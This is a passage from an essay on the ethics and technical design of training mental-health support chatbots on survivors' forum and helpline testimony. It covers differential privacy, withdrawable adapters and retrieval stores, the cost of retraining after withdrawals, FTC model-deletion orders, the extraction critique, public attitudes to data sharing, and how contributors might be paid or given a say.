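Developers can also plan for withdrawal and leakage before they train. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the finished model. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the standard definition, which requires that:

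Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

D is the training data, and D′ is the same data with one record removed or added. M is the randomized training procedure, and S is any set of its possible results. Epsilon (ε) limits how much the record can change the probability of those results. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceptions, which developers normally keep well below one divided by the number of people in the data.

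Suppose a model trained without the woman's post has a 1 per cent chance of completing a certain sentence about her sister. Ignoring δ, an ε of 0.1 means that including the post can raise this chance to at most 1.1 per cent, since e^0.1 is about 1.105. With an ε of 5, the multiplier is about 148, so the formula would allow the chance to rise to 100 per cent.

Real models often protect their training data much better than the formula requires. Training with differential privacy caps each example's influence on the weights and then adds random noise. Noor and colleagues used an ε of 5 and recovered none of their planted details in 9,600 attempts, even those that had appeared 50 times. The cap without the noise did not protect the details reliably. The private training also reduced accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 79 to 47 per cent for the Llama model and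 from 87 to 74 per cent for a larger Gemma model. A support chatbot that misunderstands people this much more often could itself do harm.

The definition protects one record, and training methods often treat each text as a separate record. This works for someone who posted once, but the protection weakens with each additional post. For a teller with 50 posts, an ε of 0.1 per post becomes 5 for all of them together. *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (2024) examines user-level privacy, in which D′ leaves out everything one person wrote. A developer then has to add more noise or use fewer posts from prolific members. The person is the right unit for testimony, and a developer who announces a value of ε should have to say whether it applies to a post or a person.

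Differential privacy has a clear advantage over unlearning because later compression or fine-tuning cannot weaken its guarantee, as long as nobody uses the original posts again. But each new training run on those posts adds to the total privacy loss, and the method does not let people withdraw their testimony.

### Adapters and stores that a community can switch off

Kim and colleagues trained a small set of added weights, called an adapter, for LLUMI. A layer's original weights might form a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers. The adapter would add two narrow tables, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096, which together hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1 per cent as many. Multiplying the narrow tables together gives a correction to the large one.

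A community could have its own adapter, trained only on its members' testimony, and switch it off if the developer broke the agreement. The community would need to hold the only copy, because a developer with another copy could keep using it or merge it permanently into the main weights. Removing one member's testimony would still require retraining the adapter.

*FlexOlmo* (2025) applies a similar idea to larger modules. Each data owner trains a module on its own machines and contributes the weights without handing over the data. Whoever runs the model can include the module or leave it out. In a test with a module trained on mathematics, the researchers could extract 0.7 per cent of the data, which would be too much if the data were stories of abuse. They recommend differential privacy for owners with sensitive data.

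If a model retrieves testimony instead of being trained on it, a community can keep the texts on its own server. When a teller withdraws, the community deletes her passages, the lists of numbers that the search software made from them, and any saved answers that quote her. Backups need a deletion date too. Anyone with access can search the store to confirm that her testimony is gone. The agreement must also forbid the developer to train on the passages it receives, because training would put the testimony into the model's weights.

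### When 50 of 5,000 tellers withdraw

An example with invented figures shows how much the choice of design matters. Suppose 5,000 tellers each contribute eight examples, 40,000 in all, and 50 tellers (1 per cent) later withdraw. Fine-tuning on the whole set takes ten hours on one chip, and the time is proportional to the number of examples. Each teller's examples are in a single shard.

If 50 of the 5,000 tellers withdraw at once, the developer of an ordinary fine-tuned model retrains it on the remaining 39,600 examples, which takes 9.9 hours. If the data is split into 20 shards of 250 tellers each, the chance that a given shard contains none of the 50 is about 0.95^50, or roughly 8 per cent. The developer must then retrain about 18 or 19 of the 20 shards, which saves very little time. Sharding helps when people withdraw one by one and the developer acts on each request immediately.

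| Design | Training time if all 50 withdraw together | Training time if they withdraw one by one |
|---|---|---|
| One model, retrained | 9.9 hours | About 497 hours |
| 20 shards | About 9 hours | About 25 hours |
| 100 shards | About 4 hours | About 5 hours |
| Retrieval store | None | None |

With 100 shards, each model would learn from only 400 examples and would probably perform poorly. The figures for shards are also optimistic for a forum, where one teller may contribute several examples. If the developer assigned a teller's eight examples at random to 20 shards, about seven shards would contain at least one of them, and her withdrawal would take more than three hours instead of half an hour.

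At an assumed $3 an hour for the chip, retraining the single model once for all 50 people costs about $30, and retraining it separately for each costs about $1,500. The developer of a small support model can't credibly claim that this is too expensive. Testing costs more, because someone should check a chatbot that serves people in crisis each time its weights change. That is a good reason to collect withdrawals and retrain every month or two, with a filter in the meantime.

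### Orders to destroy models

Regulators can sometimes force a company to delete the whole model. The Federal Trade Commission first did this in 2019, in its case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook users. The order, quoted by the law firm Mintz (2024), covered "any algorithms or equations" that originated even partly from that data. In 2021, the commission gave the photo app Everalbum 90 days to delete models developed with illegally collected data. Commissioners had previously let offenders keep such technology, according to Gesser, Rubin and Gressel.

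Locke Lord (2024), another law firm, lists similar orders against the children's diet app Kurbo, Amazon's camera company Ring, and the education platform Edmodo. CyberScoop reports that the Ring order covered algorithms derived from videos the company had unlawfully reviewed. None of these companies had trained a chatbot on testimony, but the wording of the orders would cover such a chatbot. The legal study *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* describes how other enforcers and litigants have since adopted the remedy and widened its scope.

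The FTC may now be less willing to use this remedy. Law360 reports that a settlement with the dating companies OkCupid and Match, reached after Lina Khan left as chair, does not require them to delete data. One commissioner said that all options remained open but that a remedy had to "actually solve the problem". The agency still orders companies to delete stored data, as it did with an education technology company in June 2026, according to Mealey's *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026).

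These orders depend on a legal violation, which the woman would struggle to show if Reddit had licensed her post. They also bind only the company in the case, not everyone who has its model. An order against Crisis Text Line alone would not have covered any models at Loris.ai. If a company has published its weights, strangers may have thousands of copies. An archive with a contractual right to decommission a model does not have to wait for a regulator, but it can enforce that right only against its partner.

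Testimony is harder still to remove from models trained on another model's output. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher". Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, fine-tuned a teacher with 12 billion weights and used it to train a much smaller student on the same texts. The student memorised 0.07 per cent of the examples, while a model of the same size with ordinary fine-tuning memorised 0.17 per cent. The student reproduced only 18 of the 1,955 examples that the teacher had memorised and the ordinary small model had not. Students that learned from the teacher's written output, rather than its probabilities for each fragment of text, reproduced 2.7 times as many of these examples.

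Distillation loses most of the exact wording but keeps much of the teacher model's general ability. This is fairly good news for someone who fears their testimony will be exposed, but bad news for a community that objects to the imitation itself, because the student model can learn the manner of the community's replies without containing a recognisable sentence from any member. The student's developer may never have seen the forum, and may not know that the teacher was trained on it.

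A holder can forbid its partners from training other models on its model's replies, much as Te Hiku does with its transcripts. It can also keep the model on its own machines and watch for anyone collecting replies in bulk. But users will post some replies online, and a developer who scrapes them won't have signed an agreement with the holder.

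## The charge of extraction and the case for using testimony

A developer can delete every post a forum asks it to delete and still sell a model that talks like the forum's members. Critics call this extraction, and they would object even if every step were legal. Their argument has five premises:

1. Tellers gave their accounts to get help, to help peers or to change services.
2. A company gains from those accounts.
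3. The tellers neither decide about the use nor share in the gain.
4. The product may draw people away from the community that produced the accounts.
5. It is wrong to gain from what people gave for another purpose while denying them both a say and a share.

The fifth premise is a moral judgment. The others are factual, and the evidence for them is uneven.

### How much of the charge the evidence supports

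In Lobban and colleagues' survey, more than twice as many forum users came to get help as came to help others. This hardly excuses developers who use their posts, because someone who urgently needs help is in a worse position to bargain than someone who volunteers their story.

Reddit gains from the testimony, since it has sold data licences worth $203 million. A developer's gain from a particular forum is harder to establish, given that fine-tuning on r/Anxiety made two models less warm. The charge of extraction fits LLUMI's university makers less well than it fits Reddit, although they did not ask the people who wrote the posts either.

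The claim that tellers have no say is the best supported. Communities do refuse when asked. *PeerPen* (2026), a study of a tool that helps people write supportive replies, asked moderators of mental health boards on Reddit for permission to recruit members. Several moderators declined because their members were vulnerable and because of the boards' norms about research. But they could not have stopped Reddit from licensing the same members' posts.

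Nobody knows whether chatbots will reduce activity on the forums they were trained on. The closest evidence comes from programming forums. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) estimated that activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites whose users had less access to it. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) also found a decline there, but none in Reddit's programming communities, and suggested that social ties keep people on Reddit. Support forums have such ties too. AI might even lead more people to post. Eight participants in the *PeerPen* study mostly read without posting and said they held back because they felt uncomfortable writing supportive replies.

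### What survivors objected to before chatbots

Psychiatric survivors made a similar complaint long before their words were used for AI training. *Recovering Our Stories* (2012), by Lucy Costa and colleagues, describes an event that survivors organised in Toronto because mental health organisations were using patients' stories for fundraising, teaching and research. Costa and colleagues called such stories "patient porn" because some people reveal intimate details, others find relief in watching, and others profit.

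*Mental health lived experience narratives* (Yeo, Rennick-Egglestone and colleagues, 2023), a guide from the NEON project, lists 11 ways organisations misuse stories or let them cause harm. In Indian-controlled Kashmir, hospital patients had to produce a recovery story before staff would discharge them. Elsewhere, organisations told narrators to show gratitude to the police or to services. The guide also describes co-option, in which a service takes someone's account of resisting treatment, softens it, and uses it to promote itself without changing its practices.

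Co-option can happen even when nobody edits the story. Jijian Voronka, one of Costa's co-authors, has spoken publicly for years about living on the streets as a teenager and about her brother, who died at 21 in squalid transitional housing. In *Storytelling beyond the psychiatric gaze*, she explains that she wanted the social workers and housing providers in her audiences to consider their own part in such lives, but they tended to hear a story about one person's recovery.

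Payment does not solve this problem. In *A Market of Lived Experience*, Eriksson (2023) spent 125 hours observing how a Swedish psychiatric organisation involved its patients, and found that it bought their stories much as it might buy other services. The money can matter a lot to people on low incomes, but the arrangement favoured stories that suited the organisation and left patients' groups less able to speak for patients collectively.

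Recent essays from the National Survivor User Network (NSUN), a British organisation, express the same frustration. *Lived experience without change is just storytelling* is by someone who began this work at 15, believing that it would change services. It concludes that "decision-making authority rarely shifts". *Lived Experience is Not Enough* adds that contributors often work for nothing or a token fee, and that Black and minoritised people are often paid less.

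These critics object to losing control of what a story is used for. They are not asking people to stop telling their stories. O'Donnell, in *Storytelling*, calls storytelling a source of power that has helped survivors organise.

Fine-tuning can make that loss worse. Suppose a woman writes that hospital staff held her down, and that another patient sat with her afterwards. She is comforting the reader and also accusing the hospital. A model trained to write supportive replies will mainly learn from the comfort. Voronka's audiences may have misunderstood her, but they at least heard her criticism.

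### Data colonialism and epistemic injustice

The theory of "data colonialism" explains why the charge is about more than money. *The Costs of Connection* (2019), by Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, uses the term for the way companies treat human life as a raw material that is free to take, as colonial powers treated land. On this view, paying the woman on r/SuicideWatch a cent for her post would not answer the charge, because Reddit's terms had already turned her experience into a resource.

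The comparison with colonialism has limits. Colonial powers took land by force and deprived its inhabitants of it, whereas a forum still has its posts after a developer copies them. The forum can lose control of those posts, its members' trust and perhaps the members themselves. Applying the word "colonialism" to everyone's data can also obscure the particular claims of Indigenous peoples.

"Epistemic injustice" is the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wronging someone as a person who knows things. Her 2007 book describes two kinds. Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice makes a listener believe someone less, as when a doctor dismisses a patient's account of side effects because she has schizophrenia. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people cannot make sense of their own experience, or explain it to others, because society has excluded people like them from shaping its shared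 concepts. Fricker's example is a woman harassed at work before the term "sexual harassment" existed.

A developer who collects survivors' phrases but never asks them what a good reply would be treats them as a source of material rather than as people with knowledge. But the theory also supports using testimony. Some people who hear voices find meaning in them and reject the word "symptom", and a model trained only on psychiatry textbooks may answer them in the terms they reject.

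### The case for using testimony

The strongest reason to use testimony is that many people in distress have nobody to talk to. Some wait months for therapy, some post on a forum and get no answer, and others avoid helplines because they fear what a counsellor might do. In *Crisis-line workers' perspectives on AI in suicide prevention*, a volunteer guessed that about 75 per cent of texters stop replying when a counsellor asks for a surname or an address, but stressed that the figure was not reliable. Workers thought a chatbot might reach people who fear a visit from the police. It might also leave someone without the ambulance they need.

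Many people already like the support chatbots offer. *It Listens Better Than My Therapist* (2025) analysed social media comments and found that most of the 1,950 from people who had used a language model for emotional support were favourable. But people who choose to comment are not a representative sample, and the same study cites a Pew survey in which 79 per cent of US adults said they would not want a chatbot for mental health support.

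Supporters of using testimony also argue that models need it to avoid sounding clinical or repeating stigma. The peer workers in Peng and colleagues' workshops complained about clinical language. Moore, Haber and colleagues (2025) found that the models they tested showed more stigma towards schizophrenia and alcohol dependence than towards depression. But those models had very probably already learned from many forum posts, so a shortage of testimony may not be the cause of the stigma.

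There appears to be no trial in which people seeking help used the same chatbot with and without training on peers' testimony. The history of Therabot, a Dartmouth College chatbot, is not encouraging. According to *MIT Technology Review*, its developers first trained it on conversations from mental health forums. When someone said they were depressed, that version might reply that it was depressed too. The team then tried therapy transcripts before writing its own example conversations. In a 2025 trial with 210 adults, depression symptoms fell by an average of 51 per cent among people who used the final version, considerably more than among those on a waiting list. The successful version therefore owed little to forum testimony, though a team with newer methods might make better use of it.

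Better evidence supports showing people the stories themselves. NEON gave adults in England access to its recovery stories and compared them with others who received only usual care. Among 1,023 people with problems other than psychosis, those with access rated their quality of life 0.13 points higher on a seven-point scale after a year. The gain was small, and a parallel trial among people who had experienced psychosis found no significant improvement. Still, the gain supports retrieval more than training, because participants saw or heard what a particular person had chosen to tell.

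Therefore, neither the benefit of training on testimony nor the harm to forums has been proved. Using people's testimony without giving them a say is wrong whichever prediction turns out to be right, so developers should find this the hardest part of the charge to answer. They could start by asking for permission, which many people would give.

### Who would share, and with whom

People's willingness to share data depends heavily on who would receive it. *Public opinion on sharing data from health services* (Jones, Nelder and colleagues, 2022) asked 29,275 people in the UK, 40 per cent of whom had experienced a mental health condition, about sharing de-identified records for research without separate permission each time. *Understanding Public Attitudes and Willingness to Share Commercial Data for Health Research* asked 1,534 people in the UK about data from sources such as social media,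 shopping and phones. *Health data sharing in Germany* covered health data in general.

| Data | Recipient | Willing to share |
|---|---|---|
| Free text in UK mental health records | National Health Service | 78.7% |
| Free text in UK mental health records | Companies not researching treatments | 14.9% |
| Social media, shopping and similar data in the UK | Academic institutions | 61.0% |
| Social media, shopping and similar data in the UK | Private organisations | 43.1% |
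| Health data in Germany | Public research institutions | 43% |
| Health data in Germany | Private research institutions | 29% |

In Germany, 66 per cent were unwilling to share health data with technology companies. In the larger UK survey, opinion was about evenly divided on sharing with companies that research treatments. The maker of a support chatbot might claim to be such a company, but a customer service firm like Loris.ai could not. None of these figures shows what people think about the use of forum posts, which are a form of social media but often read like health records.

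In the survey by Jones and colleagues, people with experience of mental illness were slightly more willing than others to share de-identified mental health data for research. *Experience of clinical services shapes attitudes to mental health data sharing* found the same after allowing for how satisfied people were with the health service. Of its 2,187 respondents, 89.7 per cent would share such data for research, and satisfied patients were more willing.

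But people who are willing to share still want control. In *Exploring the Views of Young People*, 76.9 per cent of participants strongly agreed that they should be able to opt out of sharing mental health data. About 11 per cent strongly agreed that they would be less likely to use mental health services if they knew that researchers would receive their data. If a helpline's users felt the same way, a data deal could make about one in nine of them less likely to seek help. In *Attitudes of Longitudinal Study Participants and Members of the Public*, 85 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that someone might use their data to make money, for instance through advertising, instead of for research.

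Jones and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a company hands over an untrained algorithm, health service staff train it on patients' records, and the company gets it back without seeing the records. Somebody must check that the algorithm has not absorbed detailed data, which is difficult when the algorithm is a language model. The surveys did not cover chatbot training, so developers cannot treat willingness to support research as permission for it.

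### What tellers could get in return

Payment for each contribution works best when someone gives up time for an interview. One participant in Buckler (2024), *Exploring "community" & the mental health lived experience landscape*, described the worst things in their life for free until other people with lived experience said, "No, you charge for this". On an anonymous forum, payment would require names and bank details. It would also reward people for inventing crises, which volunteers would then have to answer. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) warns of a similar problem with schemes like the Shutterstock Contributor Fund, which shares licensing revenue with the people who supply images. Without a good way to detect AI-generated work, contributors may submit large amounts of it to increase their share.

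A revenue share avoids paying by the post, but it usually comes to very little. Suppose a company earns £5 million a year from a support chatbot, promises 5 per cent to tellers, and trained the model on posts by 50,000 people:

£5,000,000 × 0.05 ÷ 50,000 = £5 per person per year

Administrative costs could use up much of that. The same £250,000 would pay for six peer support workers at £40,000 each. If the model had learned from 600 recorded interviews instead, each speaker would get about £417, enough to be worth sending. Individual payments therefore make more sense for a small archive than for a large forum.

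Free access to the finished tool costs the company less, but it can end. In Mental Health Platform's *Meeting of minds* (2026), the lived experience researcher Syeda Tahir asked how contributors who had helped build a tool for free could stop the company from later putting it behind a paywall. Fin Williams, founder of Rumii, an app that uses phone sensors to detect changes in young people's health, answered that the app had no paywall and would not need one unless its costs became unsustainable. That is an honest answer, but contributors who want lasting access should get it written into a contract.

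A company can share revenue from testimony without paying the people who gave it. Politico reported that Loris.ai had pledged some of its revenue to Crisis Text Line, but the charity could hardly have passed the money on to anonymous texters. The reported pledge gave no figure, and it is unclear how much the charity received. A firmer agreement would have named a percentage, reserved the money for counselling and let an independent auditor check Loris's accounts.

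Even that would not have let texters decide how their conversations were used. Eysenbach (2025), in *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent*, notes that the charity also had a non-commercial programme for sharing data with academics, so texters might well have accepted one use and refused the other. In *Response From Crisis Text Line*, the charity points out that texters can have their conversations deleted by texting DELETE. To use the service, however, they must first accept its privacy policy, which covers research on de-identified data.

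Research with creative workers suggests that payment is no substitute for the right to refuse. Most of the queer and disabled fiction writers in *Precarity and Solidarity* (2024) would rather withhold their work from AI training, and the study points out that a royalty scheme can pay writers without asking their permission. Participants in *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) worried that consenting once would not protect them as the technology improved. Someone who lets a company use her testimony to build a tool that drafts replies for volunteers may object when the company uses it to replace the volunteers. Developers should therefore settle who can refuse, and for which uses, before they discuss payment.

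### Panels without power and convenient stories

Companies often respond to this criticism by setting up an advisory panel. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, an American writer on public policy, described consultation as tokenism when nothing guarantees that anyone will act on people's views. A panel that can improve a chatbot's wording but cannot stop its release fits that description. Peng and colleagues' workshops had a similar limit, because they came too late for participants to question the project itself.

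In 2023, Buckler surveyed and interviewed people with lived experience and heard that involving them can serve as a rubber stamp. One participant described a controversial mental health product whose website mentioned "lived experience" to suggest that its makers had consulted the community. Others said organisations prefer people who are calm, articulate and only mildly critical. A health service job advert required experience "of recovery", which excluded anyone still in distress.

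Jones and colleagues, in their guidelines for DATAMIND, tell organisations not to exclude sceptics, and want patients or members of the public on the committees that decide on requests for data. This is an improvement, though the other members can still outvote them. A developer could go further and let a panel of contributors refuse any training run that uses their community's testimony. But 12 people might then block a tool that thousands would welcome. A veto would be easier to justify if it covered only the community's own testimony and left the company free to build the product from other material.

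According to Yeo and colleagues, mental health services tend to promote positive or neutral accounts and leave out people who did not recover or who rejected treatment. A developer who trains only on hopeful accounts may produce a chatbot that responds as if everyone gets better, and someone who has been ill for 20 years could find that unbearable. Upvotes can have a similar effect if members reward comforting endings.

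Some selection is reasonable. The guide warns that accounts of self-injury or eating disorders can distress readers, and no one should train a support model to imitate a detailed description of a suicide attempt. But developers can use difficult accounts without training a model to imitate them. With the tellers' agreement, they could test whether the chatbot responds decently to a man whom treatment has not helped, or to a woman who is angry at the hospital that held her down. People who have been in those situations should judge the replies, and developers should not release the chatbot until it passes.
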